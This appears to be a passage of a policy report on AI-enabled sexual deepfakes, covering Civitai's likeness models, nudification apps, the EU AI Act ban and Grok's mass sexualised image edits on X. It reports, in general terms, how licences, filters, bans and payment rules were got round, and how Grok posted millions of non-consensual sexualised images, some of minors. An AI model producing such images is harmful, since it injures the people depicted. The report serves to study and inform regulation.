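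The *Cox* rule is more lenient towards sellers than the one Ferguson proposed for the FTC Act. Ferguson would hold a company responsible for supplying a customer it knew was deceiving people, whereas Cox escaped liability despite repeated reports about its subscribers. The ruling concerns copyright law, not the FTC Act, and came three months after the FTC dropped the Rytr order.

### Responsibility is not prediction

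These legal tests mostly concern what the seller promoted, intended or knew, and whether its product has a lawful use. Predicting misuse means predicting what customers will do, which can give a different answer. The reports Cox received gave it good reason to expect more illegal downloads from the same subscribers, but the Court still found it not liable. Conversely, if a company advertised a fake-review service, the advertisement would be strong evidence of its intent, even if the service attracted only ten customers and led to little misuse.

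The law also affects how much a forecaster can learn from advertising. A vendor that knows the *Grokster* ruling has good reason to leave misuse out of its marketing, however its customers use the product, so marketing that doesn't mention misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Advertisements that openly offer the misuse, as those for some undressing apps do, are more informative because the vendor takes a legal risk by publishing them.

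In Rytr's case, the feature's name predicted the kind of misuse almost perfectly, since the feature was for writing reviews and the misuse was writing fake ones. The name gave little indication of who would benefit, such as garage-door companies, and none of how much misuse there would be.

Investigators could have estimated the amount if Rytr had kept the text its customers generated. They could have taken a random sample of the reviews, searched for the same wording on shopping and review sites, and asked those sites whether the people who posted the matches had bought the product. The search would have missed reviews that customers rewrote before posting, including the honest ones Holyoak had in mind. It would still have shown whether the 83,000 reviews of moving services were posted where people planning to move could read them.

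## Civitai and image models of real people

Rytr ran its review generator on its own servers, so it could withdraw the feature from every customer at once. Stability AI gave up that kind of control in August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as an open-weight model. People soon used it to make non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. Many got the files they needed from Civitai, a site for sharing modified image models. Stable Diffusion's licence did little to stop this, but in May 2025 Civitai removed its models of real people, partly to win over payment companies.

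### Stable Diffusion's purpose and licence

The model card for the first public version of Stable Diffusion describes it as a model for research, including research on art, design and educational tools. It warns against impersonating people without their consent. But when it discusses sexual content, it mentions only the consent of people who might see the images, not of the people shown in them.

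The licence allows anyone to use, change and share the model, even commercially, but forbids specific harmful uses, such as harassing or defaming others and exploiting children. Anyone who shares a modified version has to attach the same restrictions, so in principle those restrictions apply to every copy.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. Stability AI also supplied a filter to block sexual images, but users could easily switch it off. The company's model was trained on web data that included a substantial amount of pornography.

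Four months earlier, OpenAI had released a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, but kept the model on its own servers. OpenAI also filtered explicit images out of the training data and blocked prompts that named celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular individuals on a large scale. The two products had much the same function, so describing it could not have predicted the difference in misuse. Keeping a model on the developer's servers does not always prevent misuse, as the misuse of Grok's image editing later showed.

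### How an add-on copies a face

Stable Diffusion alone is not very good at depicting specific people, so users add a small file to it, usually made by a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

An image model stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers. Retraining all of them to draw one person would take a lot of computing power, so LoRA leaves the original tables alone and trains a small correction to some of them:

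new table = original table + (tall, narrow table × short, wide table)

If the original table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds 1,000,000 numbers. The two tables in brackets might measure 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. Together they hold only 16,000 numbers, but multiplying them gives a correction the size of the original table.

Training on photographs of one person changes only the correction, which comes to represent that person's appearance. The original model still supplies everything else, such as bodies, poses and lighting. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found creators who said they had used as few as 20 photographs. The finished file is small and easy to share, and people can combine it with other add-ons.

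### Civitai's purpose and rules

Civitai launched in November 2022. Its Hugging Face profile describes its interest as "making it easy for people to share and rate custom models". *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month.

Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context", and people could ask the site to remove their likeness. But Hawkins and colleagues noticed that the rule applied only to pictures on the site, not to pictures made with files downloaded from it. A user could publish an add-on that reproduced an actress's face as long as the sample pictures followed the rule.

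Civitai had banned sexual images of real people, but Maiberg (2025) reports in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that its users made them elsewhere. They downloaded an add-on for a person's face and another for a sex act, combined them on their own or rented computers, and posted the results on Telegram, social media and pornography sites.

### Whom the files depict

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted these files in two ways. They first listed every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Of these models, 80% were LoRA add-ons.

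The team then collected 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model, from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. From the names and descriptions, they judged that 2,081 of these models were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of the 2,081, and Hugging Face hosted 197.

Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 depicted women who worked in film or television. Others depicted musicians, adult performers and internet personalities. The "Celebrity" tag was sometimes used for people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

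The name of such a file predicts who the victim of any misuse will be, unlike the product descriptions of GPT-3 and ElevenLabs. It is much less informative about what the misuse will be. About 15% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", but well under 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw" ("not safe for work", a label for sexual or otherwise explicit material). Of the 2,081 models in the smaller sample, 257 also had names that suggested sexual content, usually because the person worked in pornography. Creators had good reason to be discreet, because openly advertising sexual images of real people would have broken Civitai's rules.

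An average of about 430 downloads per model shows that demand went well beyond the models' creators. Download counts do not measure the rate of misuse, however, because one person may make thousands of images from a single file and another may make none.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reached a similar total by a different method, using Civitai's own records. These flagged 33,804 add-ons as depicting a real person, 15% of all add-ons on the site in January 2025. One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons of any kind had "nudify" in its name and over 363,000 downloads. Its name advertised the misuse, as websites that sell undressing services do.

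Wagner and Cetinic also analysed the ratings of 40 million images on Civitai. The share rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This is weak evidence about the abuse of real people, because the images also include cartoons and invented characters. The NSFW category may also be broad. Elsewhere in the paper, they count everything above the site's mildest rating as NSFW, which would include pictures with nothing more explicit than revealing clothes.

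### Paid requests and an earlier ban

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer its virtual currency, Buzz, to whoever best fulfilled a request. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request involving a private person with no significant online presence.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025 and found that 323 of them, about 7%, asked for a real person's likeness. Of those, 289 were for likenesses of women and 31 for likenesses of men. Only 24 of the 323 were explicitly sexual, but a request for an add-on doesn't show how the customer will use it.

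Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued. They do not compare the numbers before and after the ban, so it may still have reduced the requests. Enforcement was uneven. Civitai was supposed to display a notice on requests for real people saying that it allowed only non-sexual images, but the notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests and only 58% of the sexual ones.

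### The ban of May 2025

Civitai earned money from memberships and sales of Buzz, so it depended on card processors. In April 2025 it tightened its rules under pressure from them. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money with real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find.

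The changes did not satisfy Civitai's payment processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that customers could not use cards to buy Buzz or start memberships from 23 May.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, whether famous or private, including pictures suitable for children. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week, a deadline set by the payment companies. It also cited new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, which criminalises non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI.

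Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which relied on data from Wagner and Cetinic. Maiberg quotes a prolific maker of non-consensual images who wrote on Telegram that the removals "really affect me". Other users hoped to save the files, but many were already inaccessible.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people then made fewer sexual images of real people. The nearest figures cover images of every kind on Civitai. In *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a Civitai user calculated that the number of images published in the first four days of July was 12% below the average for the same days of March to June. Four days that include an American public holiday are a poor sample.

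In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models whose creators advertised uses that the sites prohibited or restricted. Of the models they found on Civitai, 451 were added in April 2025 and 446 in May. This suggests that the April rules had little effect on new uploads, but we can't use it to judge the ban on real people, because only about 4% of the 23,947 models in the study depicted real people. The data also run to May 2026, so the counts may omit models that Civitai had deleted by then.

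### Where the files went

Users began organising an archive before the ban took effect. By July 2025, 404 Media had found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the 50,000. The true share may have been higher, since volunteers were still uploading files and the reporter could find only those listed on the archive's website. If volunteers saved the most popular models first, those files could have met much more than a tenth of the demand.

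The uploaders gave the files names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. People had to find them through links on the archive's website. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that moderation on model-sharing sites still relies heavily on what uploaders write about a file. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of the Hugging Face folders that supplied the archive with prohibited or restricted models had no description or an empty one.

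Hugging Face could have searched for the files themselves. Civitai identifies each model by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. 404 Media found the copies using these hashes and the models' old names and links. A shared list of hashes would let a site detect exact copies automatically, though any change to a file also changes its hash.

It was also unclear what Hugging Face prohibited. Hawkins and colleagues read its policy as banning models of people who had not consented. 404 Media found no explicit ban on reproducing a likeness, only one on sexual content made without consent. For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company links to models plainly meant for pornography. Hugging Face removed some but did not ban the main uploaders. One of the reported models had been on the site for almost five months by July, so it was uploaded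 before Civitai's ban and is not evidence that the ban displaced models to Hugging Face. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported that in July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics found Hugging Face was still hosting tools for sexual deepfakes.

Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, according to 404 Media (2025). But Tensor.Art also depended on payment companies. 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that the site restricted models that generate pornography or images of celebrities that July.

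Some of the sharing may also have moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of tools and files for making intimate images spiked there in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have displaced people. Tensor.Art's restrictions fit the timing at least as well, because they came in July, when the spike began, while Civitai's ban came in May.

Deleted files were still circulating in 2026. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 4chan users' links to 1,451 sexual image models. Nearly all the links led to one archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the models there at least once, but people could still download them. Cui and colleagues counted only working links, so the 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive.

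### People without a file of their own

Removing add-ons trained on named people mainly protects people for whom someone has already made one. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual AI images and videos on 4chan from January to March 2026, and judged that 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. Newer methods can work from a single photograph, so a user who wants to target a classmate does not need an add-on trained on her face.

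The models used to make the images fit this explanation. Users have shared many celebrity add-ons for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and it accounted for 36% of the fully generated images of celebrities but 18% of those of other people. These shares are estimates from a commercial detector that predicts which model made each image.

Cui and colleagues compare their 56% with the less than 5% found in earlier research and conclude that abuse has shifted towards ordinary people. The comparison exaggerates any shift, because some of the earlier work studied a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets. By contrast, users of the 4chan board could post a photograph of anyone and ask for a sexual image.

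### Licence, training data or payment?

A licence can constrain a company that hosts a model publicly and wants to stay in business. On 31 July 2025, Stability AI changed its usage policy to prohibit sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that, to comply, Civitai was removing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator. People who had already downloaded Stable Diffusion could still make whatever they liked with it.

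Stability AI had tried a different approach in November 2022 by filtering sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the modified versions of each Stable Diffusion generation on Civitai. The figures below for other models are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Generation | Models tagged as sexual | Other models (approximate) | Sexual share |
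|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 75,700 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 27,600 | 41% |

Users made about 200 times fewer sexual models with Stable Diffusion 2 than with its predecessor, but they also made far fewer models of any kind, so the sexual share fell only by half. The filter may have caused some of the overall drop, since users complained that the new version was bad at nudity. But it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, so the filter alone cannot explain its unpopularity. Anyone who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 could keep using the first version, and Stability AI appears to have trained SDXL on sexual images again.

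Payment companies did more than the licence to get files removed. Civitai's policy had left tens of thousands of models of real people online for over two years, and the site deleted them soon after it lost card payments. But a payment company's policy is no more effective than a licence if nobody enforces it. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* reported that the payment processor Stripe had served Civitai despite banning adult businesses. A payment company can cut off the income of an identifiable customer, but it has no such power over volunteers who run a free archive.

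Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles can reduce harm even when determined people get past them. That is plausible here, because someone acting on impulse may give up if the first site doesn't have what they want. But the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could have estimated it by counting new sexual images of real people on the same forums before and after May 2025, and comparing the counts for people whose add-ons had disappeared with the counts for people whose add-ons were still easy to find.

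### Lawful work that Civitai also deleted

Civitai acknowledged the "value of likeness content" when it announced the ban, and expected many creators to be frustrated. The ban applied equally to a sexualised model of an actress, a painter's model of a consenting sitter, and a model someone had trained on their own face. 404 Media mentions two deleted models of Vladimir Putin, which people could have used for satire. It is unknown how much of the deleted material was harmless, because a file that can produce a respectable portrait can usually produce a sexual image too.

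Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could require evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. Such a rule would have let Civitai keep the painter's model and the self-portrait, if it could verify the evidence. Ghosh and colleagues found one requester who told objecting users that the woman in the sample pictures was his wife. Nobody on the site could check whether she was, or whether she had agreed.

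A consent rule would not help satirists, because Putin is unlikely to approve a model made to mock him. Civitai could have exempted politicians, but many politicians are women, and people could have combined models of them with pornographic add-ons, as they did with models of actresses.

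## Nudification apps, which advertise the misuse

Making a sexual image of a particular woman with Civitai's files took some technical work, which a nudification app does for its customers. They upload a photograph of a clothed person, and the app returns a realistic fake nude of that person. Many of these services openly advertise this, so for them the stated use and the misuse are the same.

The advertised use and the misuse don't match perfectly, because adults can upload pictures of themselves, or of a partner who has agreed. Nobody appears to know what share of customers do this, but the marketing suggests that vendors expect customers to upload pictures of people who haven't agreed. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, reports promotional text about undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends".

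### Advertisements and terms of service

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification websites as a new customer would see them. The team found 24 through lists from non-governmental organisations and three articles that ranked the "top" apps, but four were offline by the final data collection in July 2024. The researchers thought uploading photographs would be unethical, so they uploaded none. Their counts therefore describe what the sites advertised, which may be more than some could deliver.

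Of the 20 sites, 18 offered automatic undressing, one swapped the subject's face onto someone else's body, and one passed the photograph to a person who did the work with AI tools for $20 an image. Nine of the 20 could also place the subject in a sexual scene, and five could change the subject's clothes, for example to lingerie. Five sold other businesses access to their software so those businesses could offer the same service under their own names.

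Nineteen sites presented themselves as specialists in undressing women, and 14 mentioned only women or girls in their text. A reader could have predicted both the kind of misuse and the sex of most victims from the home page. But Gibson and colleagues looked for sites known for undressing people, so their sample can't show how often nudification apps hide their purpose.

The terms of service were more cautious than the advertisements. Ten of the 20 sites stated in their terms that customers needed the consent of the person in the photograph, but only seven of those ten mentioned consent during ordinary use, such as just before generating an image. Seven sites required the person shown to be an adult, but they stated this only in the terms. None of the 20 verified consent. Gibson and colleagues point out that the pornography industry already has ways to do this. OnlyFans, for instance, uses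 biometric checks to compare the people in uploaded material with verified identities.

Most of the sites (the paper gives both 16 and 17) accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. An undressed image cost 31 cents on average in the cheapest paid plans.

### How many people use them

Researchers mostly estimate the sites' audiences with data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. ISD counted visitors to 181 sites and also cites a 2023 count by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (Mantzarlis, 2025) and *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) each give figures for ten leading sites.

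| Source | Sites counted | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | 34 providers | One month in 2023 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| Mantzarlis, 2025 | 10 leading sites | October 2025 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD | 10 most visited of 181 | December 2025 to February 2026 | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month |
| ISD | All 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
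| Mantzarlis, 2026 | 10 most visited | October 2026 | Over 38 million visits |

Because the three counts of ten sites use different lists, they don't establish that traffic rose fivefold within months and then fell by 30%. ISD's list includes face-swapping and image-editing tools, so its top ten may not be the sites that Mantzarlis tracked. ISD also suggests that the market has grown since Graphika's count, but ISD covered over five times as many sites, and its average site had fewer visitors (about 220,000 a month, compared with 700,000). Adding up each site's unique visitors also counts a person twice if they try two sites.

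Visits, like downloads from Civitai, are a poor measure of how many images people make. The most prolific producer that Cui and colleagues identified on 4chan made 780 of the 24,105 sexual images and videos in their study.

Surveys of victims avoid this problem. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, cite a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain, in which one in five respondents said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude when they were minors. But victims can report only the images they know about, and they may not know which product made those images.

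Revenue is harder to estimate than traffic. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites by hand, added data from outside services and produced what they believe is the first estimate of the sites' turnover, which runs into the millions. Another clue comes from affiliate programmes, which pay outsiders a commission for bringing in customers. ISD found a site that claimed to have paid affiliates over $2.6 million, at up to 40% of the revenue they brought in. If so, those customers spent at least

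$2.6 million ÷ 0.40 = $6.5 million

Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* appears to describe the same claim but could not verify it. A service recruiting affiliates has an obvious reason to exaggerate what it pays them.

### Neutral descriptions

Nudification services also depend on app stores, advertising networks and payment companies, many of which prohibit sexual deepfakes. Some services therefore present a more innocent purpose to these companies than to their customers. For example, Google's Play store carried an app called Swap Faces, a name that would also suit a harmless photo editor. Google removed it and two other apps after Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified them while reporting on nudifier advertisements. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Google said the apps had broken its policy on sexual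 content.

Payments can be disguised too. ISD followed the payment process at 28 sites and found card payments routed through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a Visa checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller and cut it off.

Other pages that link to nudification tools look like biographies. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography, portrait or social media accounts beside a link to a nudification tool. The study's headline figure is 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, but it found live manipulated images of only eight. Many of the other search results pointed to material that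 sites had removed or that may never have existed.

In some cases the neutral description may be accurate. ISD found that some articles about how to undress people in pictures mentioned general image editors and tools that fashion businesses use to change what a person is wearing. ISD did not think undressing people was the main purpose of these tools, but the tools appeared to lack safeguards against it.

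DressX, an American digital-fashion company, is harder to classify. It has worked with Lacoste and Puma and runs a children's fashion game on Roblox. Indicator's *Ever want to see how your neighbor would look* reports that the company also advertised a tool with an "Undress" option on Facebook and Instagram, and compares its marketing to that of nudifiers. The word "Undress" doesn't prove that the tool produced nudes, but a reviewer who knew only the company's reputation would probably not have thought to check.

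A neutral description is weak evidence that a product is harmless, because an ordinary photo editor and a disguised nudifier will both have one. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to see the ads shown to customers and test what the app does.

### Lawsuits, advertising bans and removals

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites. The effect of that case is hard to isolate because platforms and regulators were acting against the sites at the same time. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that after two years of such efforts, some sites had shut down but the industry as a whole had adapted.

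One reason is that an operator can stay in business after losing a site. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced four large services to one loosely affiliated network. Among the 28 sites it studied closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator.

Meta sued a company behind a network of nudifiers in June 2025 and announced new enforcement measures, partly because of Indicator's reporting, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*. Mantzarlis still counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 different tools on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and early December 2025. Total visits to the ten sites that Mantzarlis tracked were 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, and one of the best-known services had more than doubled its monthly visits. Without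 a comparison group, it is unclear whether traffic would have grown faster if Meta had done nothing.

Even a complete advertising ban might barely change the total number of visits to nudification sites. In ISD's data for the ten most visited sites, Facebook and Instagram sent 855,000 of the 161 million visits, or about 0.5%. Display advertisements accounted for another 2.7%, some of which may also have come through Meta. Over half the visits were direct, from people who had typed or saved the address. These figures understate what advertising once contributed, because they date from after Meta's crackdown and some direct visitors may first have found a site through an advertisement.

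Small services depend far more on advertising. 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* describes a service whose three web addresses had about 240,000 visitors combined, nearly all from Facebook or Instagram. A strict ban on such advertising could ruin a service like that. The largest sites could carry on as before, since Indicator found that they often rely on referrals from adult websites.

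App stores have removed or hidden some apps. ISD easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none of them in June. ISD concludes that both companies had acted. Its traffic figures cover only websites and end in March, so they can't show whether people who lost an app gave up or switched to a website.

National restrictions leave a similar gap. On 1 April 2026, 163 of ISD's 181 sites appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom. The other 18 might have closed, withdrawn from the country or been blocked, and the count does not show where their visitors went. Only two of the 163 verified that users were adults, although Britain has required robust age checks on sites and apps that host pornography since July 2025.

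Hosting companies could have a larger effect, because many sites use the same ones. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites in ISD's sample. ISD warns that operators can move quickly to another provider, so several companies would have to refuse them together.

### The EU ban

The EU has now banned the tools themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

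1. The provider intends the system to generate such material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

A product's intended purpose includes what the provider's promotional material says, so a company that advertises undressing can't escape the first rule by calling its product a photo editor in the manual. The second rule applies whatever the provider says the product is for, so it covers disguised nudifiers too. Koever (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the second rule can also cover general image generators and chatbots.

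Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They could include filtering the training data, refusing requests and scanning the output. Providers must also account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. Koever explains that if someone deliberately modifies an open-weight model, for example by removing its safeguards, the modified version counts as a new system, and that person is responsible for it.

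A tool for making intimate images of consenting adults can remain legal, but it must be able to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A ticked box is unlikely to be enough. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

The ban also applies to "deployers" who use an AI system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so other laws would normally have to cover a pupil who undresses a classmate's photograph at home. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, or realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Some of the clothing changes that Gibson and colleagues found on sale might therefore remain legal.

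National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps off their services. Fines may be difficult to collect from the operators, because none of the 14 companies that ISD identified behind the sites in its sample was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership.

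On the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites seemed to rely mainly on tick-boxes and pop-up warnings to comply with the law.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a clothed person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. Since the picture showed no real person, the test could not prove that the sites had broken the ban. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with real pictures that people have donated.

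It is far too early to know whether the ban reduces misuse. The October figures could serve as a baseline: about 6.3 million of the 38 million visits came from the EU. If the ban works, visits from the EU should fall compared with visits from elsewhere. Researchers would have to count visits to any new addresses the same operators open, and check whether Europeans are using virtual private networks, which would make their visits appear to come from other countries.

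## Grok's image editing and its restriction to paying users

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in January 2026 also owned X, formerly Twitter. Unlike nudification websites, which have to attract people who want fake nudes, Grok was already available inside a social network where people post ordinary photographs of themselves. Around New Year, X users had Grok's public account produce millions of sexualised images, many of them from photographs of real women who had not agreed. X first limited the image feature to paying users and then tried to block such images altogether.

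### What xAI advertised and what it prohibited

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's own website. It let people generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The name makes clear that the mode is for sexual images, but not whether the people in them are real.

xAI's written rules were stricter. Its acceptable-use policy forbade users to depict people's likenesses in a pornographic manner or to sexualise children, and its terms of service made users responsible for what Grok generated for them. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it commit to identifying risks that include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

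X paid less attention to the danger. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X has published three annual reports. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of them assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

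### How the images spread

A user replied to someone's photograph, mentioned @Grok and typed a sentence like "put her in a bikini", and the account posted the altered picture in the same conversation. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 whose headline said that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X, so people were already misusing Grok this way three months before Spicy Mode existed.

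Requests increased during December. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

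Musk's post advertised this kind of edit to a huge audience, so it probably contributed to the surge. But the feature had launched only two days earlier, and the outcry also made more people aware of what Grok could do. The counts don't show how much each of these contributed.

### Four estimates of the scale

Because the Grok account posted its images publicly, outsiders could estimate what share were sexualised, which is rarely possible with tools people use in private.

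*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, was the first large analysis of Grok's images. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to label whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Conger and colleagues used one model to find pictures of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

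The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research, took a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It counted an image as sexualised if someone was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or had fluid on them meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the images met this definition. The fourth estimate is an hourly count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, reported in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

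| Estimate | Period | Images analysed | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |
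| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Not reported | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The three percentages agree better than they seem to. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire appeared in

53% × 81% ≈ 43%

of all images. That is very close to the 41% from Conger and colleagues, who counted only women. If the same 81% applied to CCDH's sample, about 53% of its images were sexualised pictures of women, and the inclusion of men would explain half of the gap between 65% and 41%. CCDH's broader definition could explain some of the rest, since it covers sexual poses in ordinary clothes. Conger and colleagues also describe their own figure as conservative. The two extra days in CCDH's period matter little, because they raise the total number of images only from 4.4 million to 4.6 million.

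Oh's count comes to about 160,000 images a day, compared with an average of 200,000 for Conger and colleagues and 270,000 for CCDH, but it covers a single day, which may not be typical. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, reported a far lower figure of about one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks counted only the stream of images it observed, so its figure is not an estimate of the total.

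Oh also found that the other top five websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour. The nudification industry's customers mostly receive their results in private, so the 85-fold difference between Grok and these websites is better evidence of how much undressing material was on public display than of how much was made.

### Children, consent and victims

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and used that count to estimate a total of about 23,000. Because the count is so small, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Staff checked all the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber.

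AI Forensics' most quoted figure on minors, 2%, is the share of images in which someone appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud found that 30 of those images, or 0.15% of the whole sample, showed girls or young women in minimal attire. CCDH's share is about three times that, but CCDH used a wider definition and its sample ran a week later into January. Neither figure is a count of illegal images, although Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's definition includes swimwear, and whether a picture is illegal depends on what it shows and on the country.

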